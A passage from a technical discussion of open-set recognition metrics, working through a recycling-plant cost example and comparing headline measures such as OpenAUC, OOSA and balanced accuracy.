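Of the 500 rejected known items, 250 had the right top label, so closed-set accuracy is 4,550/5,000, or 0.91. If the items are independent, the rates and their 95 percent intervals are:

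| Rate | Value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| CCR | 0.86 | ±1.0 points |
| TPR | 0.90 | ±0.8 points |
| URR, near unknowns | 0.55 | ±2.2 points |
| URR, far unknowns | 0.95 | ±1.0 points |

The unknown share of the test set is 0.44. The developers chose 2,000 items of each unknown kind so that they could measure both URRs to within about two points, not because they expected that share at the plant. Open-set accuracy on the whole test set is 7,300/9,000, or 0.81, but this figure applies to a mix of items that a plant is unlikely to have.

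The plant labels a sample of its own waste and finds that about three quarters of the unknown items are near unknowns. The expected URR is therefore 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.95, or 0.65. The unknown share is about 0.02 on the line that handles sorted household packaging and 0.30 on the line for mixed street waste. With the rates re-weighted, the plotted curves would pass through these values:

| Unknown share π | OSA with threshold | OSA, accept everything | OSA, reject everything | Selective accuracy with threshold |
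|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Judged by open-set accuracy alone, the plant should switch the threshold off on the household line and use it on the street line. But open-set accuracy counts all errors equally, and the plant's costs are unequal. A wrong label on a known item costs 1 unit, and a known label on an unknown item costs 4 because it contaminates a bale. Workers sort every rejected item by hand, at a cost of 0.25 each, and we assume that they make no mistakes. The cost per 1,000 items is then:

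| Policy | π = 0.02 | π = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 168 | 1,263 |
| Use the threshold | 95 | 514 |
| Reject everything (sort by hand) | 250 | 250 |

The household line should use the classifier with its threshold, and the street line should sort everything by hand. On the street line, the threshold would let through 105 unknown items in every 1,000, at a cost of 420. Hand sorting is cheaper than using the threshold when the unknown share is above about 0.12.

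Sampling error doesn't affect either decision. The interval for the combined URR is ±1.7 points, which changes the cost on the street line by about 19 units. The mix of unknown items matters much more. If every unknown item on the street line were a shoe or a cable, the threshold would cost 177 units per 1,000 items, less than hand sorting. Hand sorting is cheaper there only if more than about 16 percent of the unknown items are near unknowns. On the household line, the threshold is the cheapest policy for any mix.

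A stricter threshold might cost less than either option on the street line. The plant shouldn't choose one by trying several on these test items and keeping the cheapest, because that would make the estimated cost too low. It needs separate surrogate unknowns to choose the threshold, preferably other kinds of packaging.

### The dispute over a headline figure

Researchers often want one number for ranking methods. *OpenAUC* sets four requirements for a measure: it should reflect whether known inputs get the right label, reflect whether unknown inputs get low confidence, be insensitive to the threshold, and be a single number. The paper proposes the probability that a known input gets the right label and a higher confidence than an unknown one, which meets all four requirements.

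Cruz and colleagues accept every requirement except insensitivity to the threshold. Instead, they require a measure to indicate a threshold that works on new data. For this purpose, they designed operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), which tests a threshold chosen in advance.

Both sides agree that the best threshold depends on the share of inputs that belong to no known class. *OpenAUC* concludes that a measure should leave the threshold out, because developers don't know this share during training. Cruz and colleagues reply that an engineer usually has a rough estimate of the share and can't run a system without a threshold. The two arguments apply to different stages of the work. A developer may release one model to many users with different shares, and each user then has to choose a threshold for their own stream of inputs.

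OpenAUC leaves out the threshold and averages over all levels of false acceptance, so it can hide differences between systems at a particular level. Suppose one system has a CCR of 0.80 at every FPR, and another's CCR rises in a straight line from 0.70 at an FPR of 0 to 0.90 at an FPR of 1. Both have an OpenAUC of 0.80, but the steady system is 9 points better at an FPR of 0.05 and 2 points worse at an FPR of 0.60. For this reason, *GHOST* requires the curves to be shown with any value for the area under them.

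*OpenAUC* acknowledges that its measure may be biased for applications such as self-driving cars, where only a low FPR matters, and suggests computing a partial OpenAUC over a limited range of FPR. Someone then has to choose the range, which brings back part of the choice the measure was meant to avoid. Cruz and colleagues see less need for this restriction because they consider most applications not security-sensitive.

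OOSA also depends on how the threshold is chosen. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold's quality depends mainly on how well the surrogates represent the real unknown inputs and on the proportions of known and unknown inputs. A low OOSA could therefore mean that the method is poor or that its threshold was set using unrepresentative surrogates.

*SmoothOperator* (October 2026) reports AUROC, closed-set accuracy and the area under the OSCR curve instead of OOSA, for a related reason. It objects to the extra unknown images, and also argues that a threshold set on surrogates from another dataset is not tied to the boundary between known and unknown classes in the target domain.

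This is a good reason not to use foreign surrogates, but OOSA doesn't require them. The paper's bird dataset has 100 unknown species, and a tester could set some aside for choosing the threshold, as BC and colleagues did with cattle. *SmoothOperator* also used images from other datasets as validation unknowns to tune its own method. That is less of a problem than it may seem, because poor tuning makes a method worse but doesn't make the test result inaccurate.

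The paper also defines CCR at an FPR of 5 percent as a measure for safety-critical uses. If the tester uses the test unknowns to find the threshold that gives this FPR, the result shows the CCR that is possible with an ideal threshold. A user who has to set the threshold on other inputs may get a different FPR, as BC and colleagues found with MegaDescriptor-L.

Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz reject accuracy and F-scores because results from test sets with different mixes can't be compared. They recommend balanced scores, repeated tests with different random choices of known classes, and several levels of openness. Their objection applies to a single accuracy figure on an arbitrary mix, but much less to open-set accuracy reported with CCR and URR, because a reader can use those rates to recalculate it for a different share of unknown items. Balanced scores have fixed weights, and the recycling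 plant would not want to weight known and unknown items equally on its household line.

*Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) states that accuracy and F1 don't apply to recognising individual ships by their sound. It instead reports how often the right ship ranks first, counting only ships already in the database, and how well the scores separate matching from non-matching recordings. These measures suit a comparison of scoring methods, but once an operator sets a threshold, every answer is right or wrong, so accuracy does apply.

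The choice of headline should follow from its purpose:

| Purpose | Suitable headline | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing trained models whose users are not yet known | OpenAUC | The OSCR curve |
| Comparing accept-or-reject decisions across test sets with different mixes | Balanced accuracy | TPR and URR |
| Choosing a system when the share is roughly known | OOSA, re-weighted to that share | CCR, URR and the surrogates used |
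| Security uses with a strict limit on false acceptances | CCR at a threshold set in advance for that limit | The FPR actually reached in the test |
| Deciding whether to use a system at all | Expected cost | The costs of accepting and rejecting everything |

Rabinowitz and colleagues report OSCR curves and AUROC alongside OOSA. Researchers could make the choice of headline figure matter less by publishing the true class, predicted class and confidence score for every test input. Readers could then calculate whichever figures they need, including the cost for their own share of unknown inputs.
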